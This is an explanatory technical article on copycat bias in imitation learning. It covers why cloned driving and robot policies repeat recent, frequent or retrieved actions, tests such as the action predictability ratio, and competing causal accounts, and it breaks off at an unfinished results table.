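# Copycat bias in imitation learning: why policies over-copy recent, frequent or retrieved actions, and how to detect and reduce it

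## What copycat bias is

Imitation learning builds a controller from examples. A demonstrator, often a person and sometimes a scripted program, performs a task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the demonstrator's commands. A learning algorithm then uses these records to fit a policy, which is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action. Engineers have used imitation learning to obtain policies for cars, robot arms and simulated walking machines.

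Copycat bias is a fault in which a policy trained by imitation repeats an action because it is recent, frequent or part of a retrieved example, even though the situation requires a different one. The usual example is a car that stops at a red light and stays stopped after the light turns green.

### Learning from recordings

Behaviour cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. As *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes it, the data are pairs of an observation and the action that went with it, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the actions. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

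$$\sum_t \ell\big(\pi_\theta(\tilde{o}_t),\, a_t\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at step $t$, $\pi_\theta(\tilde{o}_t)$ is the policy's output for that step, and $\ell$ measures the error between them, such as the squared difference. The formula doesn't measure whether the car arrives or the robot stays upright.

The input $\tilde{o}_t$ could be just the latest camera frame, but a car twenty metres ahead looks much the same in one frame whether it is parked or pulling away. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, note that a single forward-facing image does not show the speed of vehicles in front or the presence of vehicles alongside. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, add objects that were visible in earlier frames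 but are now hidden. The standard remedy is to give the policy an observation history, $\tilde{o}_t = [o_t, o_{t-1}, \dots, o_{t-H+1}]$, which contains the last $H$ observations. One would expect this extra information about the state of the world to help. The conventional worry was only that a longer input might need a bigger model, which could then overfit a limited set of demonstrations.

Prediction error on recordings is easy to measure, but the goal is a policy that performs well in a rollout, a run in which it acts for itself and its actions affect what it sees next. Suppose a cloned driver steers slightly too far right. The next image shows the kerb closer than a competent driver would normally let it come. The recordings offer little guidance about such images, so the next action is likely to be worse. The gap between the situations in the demonstrations and those the policy meets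 in its own rollouts is called distribution shift. Because the policy's own actions help to produce this shift, a policy with low error on recordings can still drive badly.

### The traffic light

Wen and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2020 with a car that waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. Suppose the recording has 100 steps and the driver switches once, from brake to throttle. The first step has no previous action to copy, so 99 actions remain to predict. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 98 of them right. It misses only the step at which the driver pulls away, an error rate of about 1%.

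A policy that instead looks at the light and acts on its colour, but errs on 3% of steps, gets about three of the 99 wrong. By behaviour cloning's only standard, the copying policy is better. It would also score better on held-out recordings, which engineers keep out of training to check for overfitting, as long as drivers switch actions just as rarely in them.

In a rollout, the ranking of the two policies reverses. The policy that responds to the light sometimes brakes for no reason, but it can correct itself a step later. The copying policy starts with the brake on, and each time it brakes, braking becomes the previous action it copies at the next step, so the car stays stopped even after the light turns green.

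In the recording, the policy copies the driver's previous action. If it misses the switch, the driver has already pressed the throttle by the next step, so the policy gets only one prediction wrong. On the road, the policy copies its own previous action, and no driver makes the switch for it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) make this point about the same scene in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. They also generalise the comparison of 1% with 3%, arguing that training favours the copying policy whenever the share of steps at which copying fails is smaller than the prediction error of the policy that would act best. They concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, because another policy might predict and drive better than the copying policy.

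Copycat bias can occur even when the network is not given the previous action as an input. If two successive frames of a street are identical, the car was standing still and the driver was presumably braking. So the frames that supply the motion information a single frame lacks also reveal the last action.

The failure also occurs away from traffic lights and in tasks other than driving. Wen and colleagues (2020) found that some policies trained to imitate Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, never started moving from rest. The failure can also be partial. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, a pedestrian steps into the road and the expert brakes at once, but the copycat agent usually brakes late or not at all.

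### When repeating is right

The driver in the recording also repeated an action on 98 of 99 steps, and was right to each time, because a driver should hold the brake through a red light. Most control tasks involve similar repetition, since steering, speed and joint movements change smoothly. An agent that switched actions at every step would be useless. You can therefore tell very little about a policy from a high repetition rate.

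Copying does harm when the situation changes in a way that should change the action, but the policy repeats its previous action. In the traffic-light recording, only one step in 99 calls for such a change, so a policy that always copies its previous action can still match the demonstrator at almost every step. A policy's tendency to repeat actions is best judged against the demonstrator's. The action predictability test does this by measuring whether the policy's next action is easier to predict from its past actions than the demonstrator's is.

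Ignoring some new observations can even help. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies for simulated robot arms on scripted demonstrations built to resemble human ones. On two tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely. Policies that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement at 50 steps per second, did far better, although they ignored new observations while carrying out those actions. This is not copying in the sense of the traffic-light example, because the 25 actions are a plan and need not resemble one another. But it shows that a policy isn't necessarily at fault when it doesn't react to the latest frame.

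### How the problem got its names

Engineers knew of the problem long before it had a name. In the mid-2000s, LeCun, Muller and colleagues described a 50 cm truck that steered around obstacles by camera in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*. Its network was trained on a human driver's steering and received one pair of stereo images at a time, with no memory. They wrote that several frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out, but would also have revealed the truck's current rate of turn. Because steering is smooth, that rate predicts the next steering angle very well, so a network trained on several frames would learn to keep turning at the same rate, and the robot would "simply turn in circles". They gave this as their reason for using single frames, but reported no measurements comparing the two designs.

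*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes the same danger in a Waymo driving system that takes the car's past positions as an input. The network might learn to stop at a stop sign only when those positions show the car already slowing down, as they do in recordings where the human driver has begun to brake. When driving on its own, such a network would run the sign because no human has started braking for it.

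In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without the car's past positions drawn into an overhead view. Adding the past positions improved perplexity on held-out recordings from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower perplexity means the model predicts the expert's actions better). But the average distance driven between interventions fell from 268.95 to 144.92, and collisions per 100 metres rose from 3.38 to 6.49. Wang and colleagues attributed the worse driving to behaviour cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data, which is an odd explanation because the model predicted unseen recordings better than before.

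*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) described an "inertia problem", in which cars driven by cloned policies stopped too often and had trouble starting again. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described a broader problem, which covers any case where a policy attributes the expert's action to something that merely accompanied it. In the paper's example, a camera view includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on that view can learn to brake when the indicator is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause. A policy trained with the dashboard masked out drives better, even though it has less information. The text of the paper mostly uses the term "causal misidentification", but later writers adopted "causal confusion"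 from the title.

Wen and colleagues introduced the term "copycat problem" in 2020 for the case in which the expert's previous action is mistaken for a cause. They considered it the most common form of causal confusion, and noted that de Haan and colleagues had demonstrated causal confusion in general by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In 2021 they described inertia as a special case of the copycat problem. They also stressed that a policy with history can still outperform one without it, even when copying keeps the gain smaller than it should be.

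Usage has since become looser. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, applies the phrase to any model that appears to do well while relying on unintended shortcuts in its data. That definition doesn't require repeated actions, so it would include an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them.

Despite the names given to the problem, a policy that gets worse when it receives history may or may not be copying, and the drop in performance alone doesn't show which. Park and Levine gave some of their policies the past 24 states as well as the current one and trained them on an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, which rules out overfitting and shortage of data. These policies fitted the demonstrations better than policies without history, but they could still perform worse. Park and Levine consider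 two explanations, that the policies copy the previous action or that a longer input leaves more room for unfamiliar combinations at test time, and they do not claim to know which is right. In the driving results of Wang and colleagues, adding a road map to the overhead view also shortened the distance between interventions, from 268.95 to 218.94, even though a road map does not record the driver's last action.

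### Four forms of copying

An imitation policy can lean on four different kinds of repetition.

A policy can repeat its last action. Wen and colleagues defined the copycat problem this way, and "copycat" has the same meaning in most of the driving and robotics literature.

A policy can also favour the most common action in its training data. If 90% of the recorded steering is straight ahead, a policy can score well by always steering straight, even on bends. The cause is usually called dataset bias or imbalance. At a traffic light, this tendency can have the opposite effect to repeating the last action. If the recordings mostly show moving cars, a policy that always chose the most common action would pull away promptly on green but would also run red lights.

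A policy may instead repeat the most common action in its context, meaning the history, examples or prompt text on which a sequence model conditions its choice. If an agent's log contains seven unrewarded presses of one button and one rewarded press of another, the agent may still press the first button again. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) call this tendency in language-model agents frequency bias. Frequency here means how often an action appears in the context, regardless of the training data, and the most frequent action need not be the most recent.

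Finally, a policy may repeat a retrieved action. A retrieval-augmented policy looks up similar stored experience when it acts, and the action it finds may suit the old scene but not the new one. For example, a robot arm may reach for where the cup stood last time. Still, following a stored example often helps. Park and Levine suggest that heavily overfitted policies may do well because they follow the nearest demonstration closely and so stay near familiar states, but they leave a quantitative test of this to later work.

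Copying a recent action can be hard to distinguish from copying a frequent one. Codevilla and colleagues studied driving policies that received a single image and the current speed, with no earlier frames. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary. When such a policy stays stopped, it could be repeating its last action, which a speed of zero reveals, or choosing the most common action for stationary cars. The first explanation suggests hiding the speed, while the second suggests adding recordings of cars setting off.

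The four forms of copycat bias may not share a mechanism, although in each the repeated action is an easy guess that is usually right. Wen and colleagues proposed in 2020 that policies copy the last action when expert actions are strongly correlated over time and the history reveals them. A preference for the most common action in the training data requires only an unbalanced dataset, so even a policy with no history can have it. Testing for a shared mechanism would require situations in which the last, most common and retrieved actions all differ, so that the policy's choice shows which one it follows. It would also require trying the same remedies on different forms. If a training method stops a car from repeating its last action but does not change an agent's preference for the most common button, the two biases probably have separate causes.

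## Testing whether a policy copies

Engineers most often check prediction error on held-out recordings, but this can't reveal copying. The tests that can detect it range from reanalysing the recordings, which takes almost no effort, to retraining the policy several times.

### Held-out prediction error

In 2021, Wen and colleagues trained policies to imitate a scripted driver in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and tested them on 100 drives in dense traffic. Adding six earlier frames to the policy's input lowered its squared error on held-out recordings from 0.01464 to 0.01395, but also lowered the share of drives it completed from 42.7% to 33.0%. Choosing between the policies by held-out error would have selected the worse driver.

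Held-out error and driving sometimes improve together. When the same team hid the car's speed from the policy, adding earlier frames cut held-out error from 4.989 to 2.055 and raised the share of completed drives from 9.2% to 25.7%, because the earlier frames supplied speed information that the policy otherwise lacked. Lower held-out error can therefore accompany either better or worse driving.

A policy can also behave better despite having higher held-out error. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an adversarial training method that Wen and colleagues proposed in 2020 raised held-out error from 0.0049 to 0.0087, while average reward rose from 293 to 1,086.

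The recordings are more useful if you measure the error separately at different moments. In the 2021 study, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the driver's next action from past actions alone. The 10% of steps where this network did worst were mostly moments when the driver changed action. At those steps, adding history to the driving policy raised its error from 4.222 to 4.808, while at all other steps it lowered the error from 1.157 to 1.016. Copying would produce this pattern, as it did at the traffic light.

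But this split can miss copying. With the speed hidden, history reduced error at the switches too, from 11.059 to 7.588, because the single-frame policy was so poor. Errors that cluster at the switches are also not enough to show copying. The single-frame policy's error was also more than three times as high there as elsewhere, so those steps are hard for any policy. The informative comparison is between policies with and without history at the same steps.

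### The action predictability test

Rollouts allow a more direct check, the action predictability test. Wen and colleagues introduced it in 2020, using six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: five with walking or running robots and one with an arm that reaches for a target. Their policies received joint positions but not velocities, so a policy needed at least two observations to estimate how the robot was moving.

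1. Record an expert and train a clone on the recordings, with the current and previous observations as input.
2. Run the clone in the simulator and record its actions.
3. Train a two-layer network to predict each of the clone's actions from the nine before it. This network sees nothing of the robot or its surroundings.
4. Measure the network's mean squared error on rollouts kept out of its training.
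5. Repeat the last two steps on the expert's actions, with a fresh network.

The action predictability ratio is then

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{error on the expert's actions}}{\text{error on the clone's actions}}\right)$$

A value of zero means the clone is exactly as predictable as the expert, and a positive value means it is more predictable. In HalfCheetah, the errors were 9.81 for the expert and 2.97 for the clone, a ratio of 3.30, so the value is ln(3.30) = 1.19. The clone earned an average reward of 820, or 61% of the expert's 1,336.

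| Task (scale of errors) | Expert's error | Clone's error | Log ratio | Clone's reward as share of expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (×10⁻²) | 9.81 | 2.97 | 1.19 | 61% |
| Reacher (×10⁻⁵) | 1.46 | 0.32 | 1.52 | not meaningful |
| Walker2d (×10⁻²) | 2.47 | 0.46 | 1.68 | 24% |
| Hopper (×10⁻³) | 8.60 | 1.07 | 2.08 | 16% |
| Ant (×10⁻²) | 6.91 | 0.66 | 2.35 | 75% |
| Humanoid (×10⁻¹) | 6.93 | 0.18 | 3.65 | 11% |

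Reacher has no percentage because its rewards are negative (−64 for the clone and −10 for the expert).

All six clones were more predictable than their experts. Wen and colleagues also plotted the ratio against the share of reward and concluded that policies that copy more tend to perform worse. HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid follow that order. Ant does not, because its clone kept 75% of the expert's reward despite having a higher ratio than Hopper's. Across the five tasks with usable percentages, the correlation is about −0.45, which is weak evidence from so few points. The tasks also differ in difficulty and in the amount of data, from 1,000 recorded steps for Ant to 200,000 for Humanoid, and either difference could affect both the ratio and the share of reward. Comparisons within a task are more persuasive. In all six tasks, the adversarial method made the policy less predictable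 and raised its reward.

### Could noise explain the result?

A clone can be more predictable than its expert without copying anything. Suppose each expert action is an intended action plus random jitter with variance $\sigma^2$. Past actions contain no clue to the next jitter, so the prediction error on the expert's actions is at least $e + \sigma^2$, where $e$ is the error in predicting the intended action. A clone trained on squared error learns the average action for each situation and leaves the jitter out, so the error on its actions is roughly $e$. The ratio becomes

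$$\ln\left(\frac{e + \sigma^2}{e}\right)$$

If the jitter's variance is nine times $e$, the ratio is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, close to the value for Ant.

Whether this happened depends on how the demonstrations were made. According to the appendix, Wen and colleagues trained the experts with TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then ran them in the simulator to collect data. Such an expert normally outputs a mean action and a spread around it. One can run it by sampling an action from that spread or by always taking the mean, and Wen and colleagues don't specify in the appendix which they did.

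One conference reviewer of Wen and colleagues' paper objected that a clone tends to average out contradictory actions, which would make it more predictable even without copying. The reviewer asked for a comparison with a clone that had no history. Another complained that the expert data was "very clean" and unlike real demonstrations. If so, the noise explanation would be much weaker. A third asked for a fitted line on the plot and an explanation of Reacher and Walker2d, which looked like outliers.

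In their reply they added the control, but gave the history-free clone the full state, including velocities, because joint positions at one instant don't provide enough information. In Humanoid, the error on this clone's actions was 6.32, close to the expert's 6.93 and far above the 0.18 for the clone with history. Averaging out noise can't explain a gap that large. The gap was also wide in Ant, at 3.56 against 0.66. But in HalfCheetah the history-free clone's error was 3.32, not far from the 2.97 of the clone with history, and in Reacher the two errors were 0.33 and 0.32. Most of the extra predictability in those two tasks therefore appeared without any history. The control isn't perfect, because velocities may carry some trace of the last action.

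They reported that an inverse-proportion curve fitted the plot with an $R^2$ of 0.74, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for Ant. They described predictability as one symptom, which the task and the demonstrations also influence, and said the outliers were difficult to explain. They also conceded that cloning from observation histories had not shown the copying problem in some environments, including the Atari game Pong. They gave no measurements for Pong, so the reason remains unclear. Two reviewers raised their scores after the reply, and the other two kept theirs.

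Anyone repeating the test should therefore run the expert without random noise if possible, and compare the policy with a history-free clone as well as with the expert.

### The test on cameras and robot arms

Wen and colleagues repeated the test on camera-based driving in 2021. The prediction error was 1.602 for the expert, 0.966 for the clone with history and 0.741 for the clone with history but no speed reading. The last policy was the most predictable of the three, but history had nearly tripled the number of drives it completed.

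Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied a shorter version of the test to three simulated robot-arm tasks. Their network predicted each action from only the previous one, and they did not take the logarithm of the ratio, so 1 rather than 0 marks equality with the expert. Policies trained by regression, which output a single best guess, scored above 1. Diffusion policies, which start with random numbers and refine them step by step into an action, scored roughly 0.01 to 0.1. The researchers concluded that these newer policies have the opposite fault and make too little use of their past actions.

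Their reading is plausible, and a training method that moved the ratio back towards the expert's level also raised success rates. But a low ratio doesn't rule out copying. A diffusion policy samples its actions, and that randomness alone lowers the ratio, just as jitter in an expert raises it. A policy that repeated its last action with a little random error would be copying at every step, yet it could still score below 1 against a smooth expert.

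### Changing the past while the present stays fixed

The predictability test examines a policy's actions, from which we have to infer what the policy relies on. We can also examine the network's internal features. In Hopper, Wen and colleagues trained a separate network to recover the previous action from the clone's internal features and the current action. Its error was 0.38 × 10⁻³, compared with 5.00 × 10⁻³ when it had only the current action, so the clone's features evidently held detailed information about its last action. But a network may not use all the information it holds, so this result is stronger evidence that the clone could copy than that it did.

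One can test whether the policy uses the information by changing the past frames and keeping the current one. Chuang and colleagues did this with driving policies in CARLA, using held-out moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep going. They replaced every earlier frame with a copy of the current one, so the car appeared to have been standing still. The road ahead was unchanged, and a stationary car on a clear road should set off. The ordinary policy with history switched to stopping in 40.88% of these moments. Two policies trained with remedies for copying did so in 22.96% and 16.18% of cases, respectively.

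Chuang and colleagues treat these percentages as error rates because, they argue, nothing in the scenes called for a stop. However, they selected moments by the car's speed and the policy's original choice, without checking the road for a reason to stop. Copying one frame also makes all other traffic appear stationary. If the car in front was pulling away, the altered history shows it standing still, and braking could be sensible. Some of the 40.88% may therefore be correct responses to a false history. The ranking of the three policies is more reliable than any single figure because all three faced the same kind of alteration.

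Even an error doesn't show whether the policy is repeating its last action or choosing the most common one for a stationary car. If the previous action is an explicit input, one can change only that input and see whether the next action changes. If the policy sees the road through cameras, a simulator could bring the car to the same place at the same speed, once while braking and once while accelerating. Any difference in the policy's next action would then come from the history. With language-model agents, it is simpler to repeat an action in the prompt.

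De Haan and colleagues used interventions to search for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. Their method trains a single policy that can run under many different assumptions about which inputs matter, then tests it in the environment or consults the expert to find the assumption that works. The number of possible assumptions doubles with each added input. Wen and colleagues noted in 2021 that the method had been shown to work with at most 30 input dimensions, and they couldn't extend it to images.

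### Measuring reaction delay

A policy that copies should switch actions later than the expert does. To test this, a researcher can pick events that call for a new action, such as a light turning green or a pedestrian stepping out, and count how many steps the expert takes to respond. The researcher then starts the policy in the simulator shortly before each event and counts its steps to respond. Runs in which the policy never responds should be counted separately, because an average over the successful responses would leave out the worst failures.

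Making the same count on the recordings helps distinguish copying from slow perception. On recordings, a policy that copies will switch about one step after the expert does, but in a rollout it may switch much later or never. Slow perception should cause similar delays in both.

Policies can also react late for reasons other than copying. People take time to react, so a recording pairs each human action with a frame that appeared slightly after the one that prompted it. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020) found that correcting for this delay improved game-playing clones, and recommends assigning each action to the observation 100 milliseconds earlier. A policy trained on uncorrected recordings may reproduce its demonstrator's delay. Measuring the policy's delay relative to the expert's, rather than from the event alone, removes most of this effect. Policies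 that commit to several actions at once also react late by design. Those of Torne and colleagues carried out eight steps at a time, so they could not respond to an event just after the start of a batch until the next batch began.

Published evidence of delay in driving is mostly examples. Chuang and colleagues reported that in many failures of their ordinary policy with history, the car stopped for an obstacle and never set off again, causing a high rate of timeouts. Overall scores can hide this fault. In 2021 Wen and colleagues built a toy world with one car, a straight road and a single traffic light. The policy with history sometimes stopped at an apparently random spot and stayed there. It still had a success rate of 95.1%, compared with 97.2% for the policy without history, and its rate varied by 4.5 points between training runs. Checking where the policy got stuck would have revealed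 the problem sooner than the score did.

### Comparing history lengths

One can also train the same policy with several history lengths and compare the rollouts. This test requires the most compute of any here, and its results are the hardest to interpret because a longer input changes much more than the opportunity to copy.

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies for robot arms, varying the task, the amount of data, the network design and the length of history. On a simple lifting task, longer histories did no harm, regardless of the amount of data. On two harder tasks, they reduced success when data was scarce, but the reduction shrank as data grew. With long histories, the performance of one common transformer design collapsed in many cases, while a convolutional design performed much better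 on the same tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues also distinguished failures of memory from failures in handling the block. In one task, the robot pushes a block to the centre, moves away, and then pushes the block back to the side it came from, so the policy must remember which side that was. When trained on half the usual data, policies with long histories often couldn't complete the two pushes, but when they did, they usually pushed the block to the correct side. Their problem was handling the block, which Agarwal and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting to a small dataset. They add that nobody has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion explains such failures in diffusion policies.

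Comparing performance across history lengths can flag different policies than measuring how predictable their actions are. Torne and colleagues found that diffusion policies got clearly worse when they received history, while regression policies did not. But the regression policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's. A team that looked only for a drop in performance would have suspected the diffusion policies of copying. On real robots, diffusion policies with history and no special training tended to miss grasps and place objects inaccurately, while those without history replaced the wrong object or scooped the wrong number of times.

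A result from a small pilot policy may not hold for a large one. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) used more than 8,300 hours of human video-game play and linked larger scale to better causal reasoning. These tests are therefore worth rerunning when the model or dataset grows.

| Symptom | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Adding history lowers held-out error, but rollouts get worse | Copying is possible, as is trouble with unfamiliar histories; split the error at the expert's switches |
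| History raises error at the switches and lowers it elsewhere | Copying the last action |
| The clone is more predictable than both the expert and a history-free clone | Copying the last action |
| Clones with and without history are equally predictable, and more so than the expert | Averaging out noise in the demonstrations |
| The clone is less predictable than the expert | Random sampling of actions, or too little use of history; copying remains possible |
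| Freezing the earlier frames makes a moving car stop on a clear road | Reliance on apparent past motion |
| The policy lags by one step on recordings and never switches in rollouts | Copying the last action |
| The policy lags by a similar amount on recordings and in rollouts | Human reaction time in the data, or slow perception |
| With a long history, the robot remembers the goal but fumbles the object | Too little data, or an unsuitable network design |

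## Why imitation teaches a policy to copy

A predictability test can show that a policy copies, but not why it learned to. Researchers have proposed several causes, some of which can operate together. The proposals differ most on whether more demonstrations of the same kind would stop the copying.

### Correlated actions that the history reveals

In 2020 Wen and colleagues proposed that copying arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and a policy can easily recover past actions from the observation history. The correlation makes the previous action a good guess at the next one, and the history gives the policy access to it.

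A driver's previous action can help predict the next one without causing it. A causal graph of the traffic light example, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows why. One arrow runs from the light to the driver's action at the same moment. Another runs from the light at one moment to the light at the next, because a red light usually stays red. No arrow runs directly from the driver's previous action to the next one. The two actions match because the driver responds both times to a light that hasn't changed. The previous action does have an arrow to the car's motion, which the camera records. A policy can therefore infer the previous action from the recorded motion and use it to guess the next.

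Suppose a passenger pressed the brake for one step just as the light turned green. The driver would still pull away at the next step because the driver responds to the light, but a copying policy would keep braking. Recordings contain no such interference, so the driver and the copying policy look almost the same in them.

In real tasks, the previous action does affect the next one through the scene, since braking slows the car and a slower car calls for different actions. Sometimes it also matters directly, as when a driver who has begun to overtake should normally finish. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that control often has to depend on past actions to be smooth. Removing all information about the past would therefore damage a policy too.

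If Wen and colleagues are right, removing either condition should stop the copying. The second looks easier to remove because an engineer controls the policy's inputs, but the same information tends to reach the policy through another input. The agile-flight policy in *Aero-VPA* (2026) copied the last velocity command it had sent. When the developers withheld that command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead, presumably because an aircraft soon reaches its commanded velocity.

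The first condition is harder to test on its own because the six simulated robots in Wen and colleagues' study differed in other ways besides how correlated their experts' actions were. A direct test would keep the robot and task the same and vary only how often the expert changes action.

### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues had already run experiments in 2019 that satisfied the second condition by construction. They used MountainCar (in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley), the one-legged Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added the expert's previous action to the numbers describing the state. In the Atari games, they drew a symbol for that action on the screen. The comparison policies received random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the unaltered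 image in the Atari games. Both groups of policies had the same network design and demonstrations.

All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies that weren't given the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the policies given the symbol had lower held-out error but played worse.

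These results are easier to interpret than a comparison of history lengths. The added input was small, and the comparison policies managed without it, so neither missing information nor a much larger input can explain the drop in performance. But the experiments were artificial because the policy received the previous action directly as an input. In most real systems, a policy has to infer it from images or joint positions.

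De Haan and colleagues tested whether the misleading input in MountainCar could be identified from the recordings alone. They measured each input's mutual information with the expert's action, which is the number of bits one variable reveals about another. The two state variables that caused the action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with it. The previous action, which did not cause it, shared 0.654 bits, so the strength of the association did not show which inputs were causes.

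A standard method of causal discovery measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. The three figures then fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, which, taken literally, means that none of the three variables is a cause. The method fails because MountainCar is deterministic. The previous state and action fix the present state exactly, so the present state adds no information, even though the expert is responding to it. Many physical tasks are at least partly deterministic, and de Haan and colleagues concluded that finding the right causal graph requires intervention.

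Their own method works in four steps.

1. Represent each possible graph as a list $G$ of ones and zeros, with one entry for each input. A one means that the input is a cause of the expert's action. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ lists.
2. Train one network on the demonstrations, and draw a new random list for each example. The network computes $\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\, G])$, where $X \odot G$ is the state with every input marked zero blanked out. After training, each choice of $G$ gives a different policy.
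3. Score some of these policies. One version runs each policy for an episode and records its total reward. The other collects states in which the policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and checks which policies match the answers.
4. Fit a linear model that assigns each input a weight according to the scores, use the weights to choose which lists to try next, and finally keep the most probable list.

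The linear model makes the search tractable because the search has to estimate only $n$ weights to choose among $2^n$ graphs. The model assumes that each input helps or harms roughly independently of the others.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the version that used reward needed only tens of episodes to recover most of the performance lost because of the previous action. The lists it chose included the true causes and excluded the previous action. The version that consulted the expert also found the right lists with few questions. DAgger, a method that repeatedly asks the expert to label the states a learner visits, needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach comparable rewards.

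For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The reward version then matched the policies without the symbol in Pong and UpNDown, and improved on the confused policy in Enduro. Asking the expert did not help in these games, and they suspect this is because agreement with the expert is a poor substitute for reward.

The method also needs each input to represent one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together with a fixed rotation, reward fell from −137 to −145 for the version that used reward and from −140 to −165 for the version that used the expert. In 2020 Wen and colleagues tried the method on robots whose policies saw two successive sets of joint positions. It ran on four of the six tasks and earned less than an ordinary clone with history in all four. In Hopper, for example, it earned 145 and the clone earned 293.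 They attributed this to the method's failure to separate the inputs into distinct factors. With joint positions, no single input contains the previous action, so the method has no single entry to set to zero.

In the 2019 experiments, De Haan and colleagues also tested GAIL, which trains a policy through its own rollouts until they resemble the expert's. In Hopper, GAIL performed about equally well with and without the previous action as an input, though training took around 1,500 episodes. This points to a different explanation, that the previous action does harm when the policy hasn't been trained under the conditions it will face.

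### Feedback from the policy's own actions

Spencer and colleagues argue that the problem is feedback, and that "causal confusion" is the wrong description of it. A confounder influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, which distorts the relation between them. De Haan and colleagues treated the previous state and action as confounders. But Spencer and colleagues point out that all the variables in those experiments were observed, so with unlimited data covering every situation, behaviour cloning would recover the expert's policy whether or not the previous action was included as an input.

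They attribute the problem to limited data, a network that can't represent the expert's policy, or both. A policy trained under these limits will inevitably make some errors, and if it relies on its previous action, it can keep repeating each error during a rollout, as in the traffic light example.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Take a policy that, whenever the scene calls for a new action, leaves its last action with probability $p = 0.05$ per step. Let $E$ be the average number of steps it takes to react. The first step always counts, and with probability $1 - p$ the policy is then back where it started, so

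$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad E = \frac{1}{p} = 20$$

The policy can hold the old action for much longer than average. The chance that it is still doing so is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, after 20 steps and about 5% after 60 steps.

On a recording, each such mistake lasts only one step, so the same policy makes 0.95 errors on average at each switch. In a rollout it makes 19 on average, because its first correct action comes, on average, on the twentieth step. The probability of leaving the old action is the same in both cases, but the policy makes twenty times as many errors when its input contains its own past actions instead of the recorded ones.

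According to Spencer and colleagues, whether such errors can be repaired depends on whether the policy could in principle match the expert and whether the expert visited the states the policy will reach. They distinguish three regimes of covariate shift, their term for distribution shift.

In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, so more data drives the error towards zero and leaves no error for the feedback to amplify.

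In the Goldilocks regime, the network can't match the expert exactly, but the expert visited every state that the policy will reach, if only occasionally. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's error rate on the expert's states and $T$ the length of the task in steps. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the expert did. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost of the cloned policy, compared with the expert, is then at most

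$$\min(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon)$$

In the hard regime, the network can't match the expert and the policy reaches states the expert never visited, so $C$ is infinite and only the bound $T^2\epsilon$ remains. An expert can lower this bound to $uT\epsilon$ by labeling the states the policy visits, but recordings made in advance can't.

With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and $u = 1$, the bound is 10 in the hard regime. In the Goldilocks regime with $C = 5$, it is 0.5, and with an expert available it is 0.1. These are worst cases, and a given policy may do much better.

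The traffic light can fall into either of the last two regimes, depending on the policy's input. If the input is the colour of the light and the previous action, one example in 99 has a green light with the brake on, and it shows the correct response because the driver pulls away at that step. If the input is the last five frames, a policy that fails to respond to the change will soon receive five green frames in a row from a standstill. The recording contains no such sequence because the driver left at once. A longer history can therefore turn a rare input into one that is absent from the training data.

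For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to estimate which demonstrated states it visits more often than the expert did. Training then gives those states more weight. If the estimated ratio of the policy's visits to the expert's is accurate, the bound no longer depends on $C$, and the expert doesn't have to be queried again. In the traffic light example, if the policy got stuck at the light, training would give more weight to the single step at which the driver pulls away.

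The researchers could not show a benefit on standard benchmarks, because ordinary cloning already did nearly as well as the expert. This result is also relevant to the dispute. They trained clones with and without the previous action as an input, using 25 expert runs per task.

| Task | Expert's reward | Clone's reward | Clone's reward with previous action added |
|---|---|---|---|
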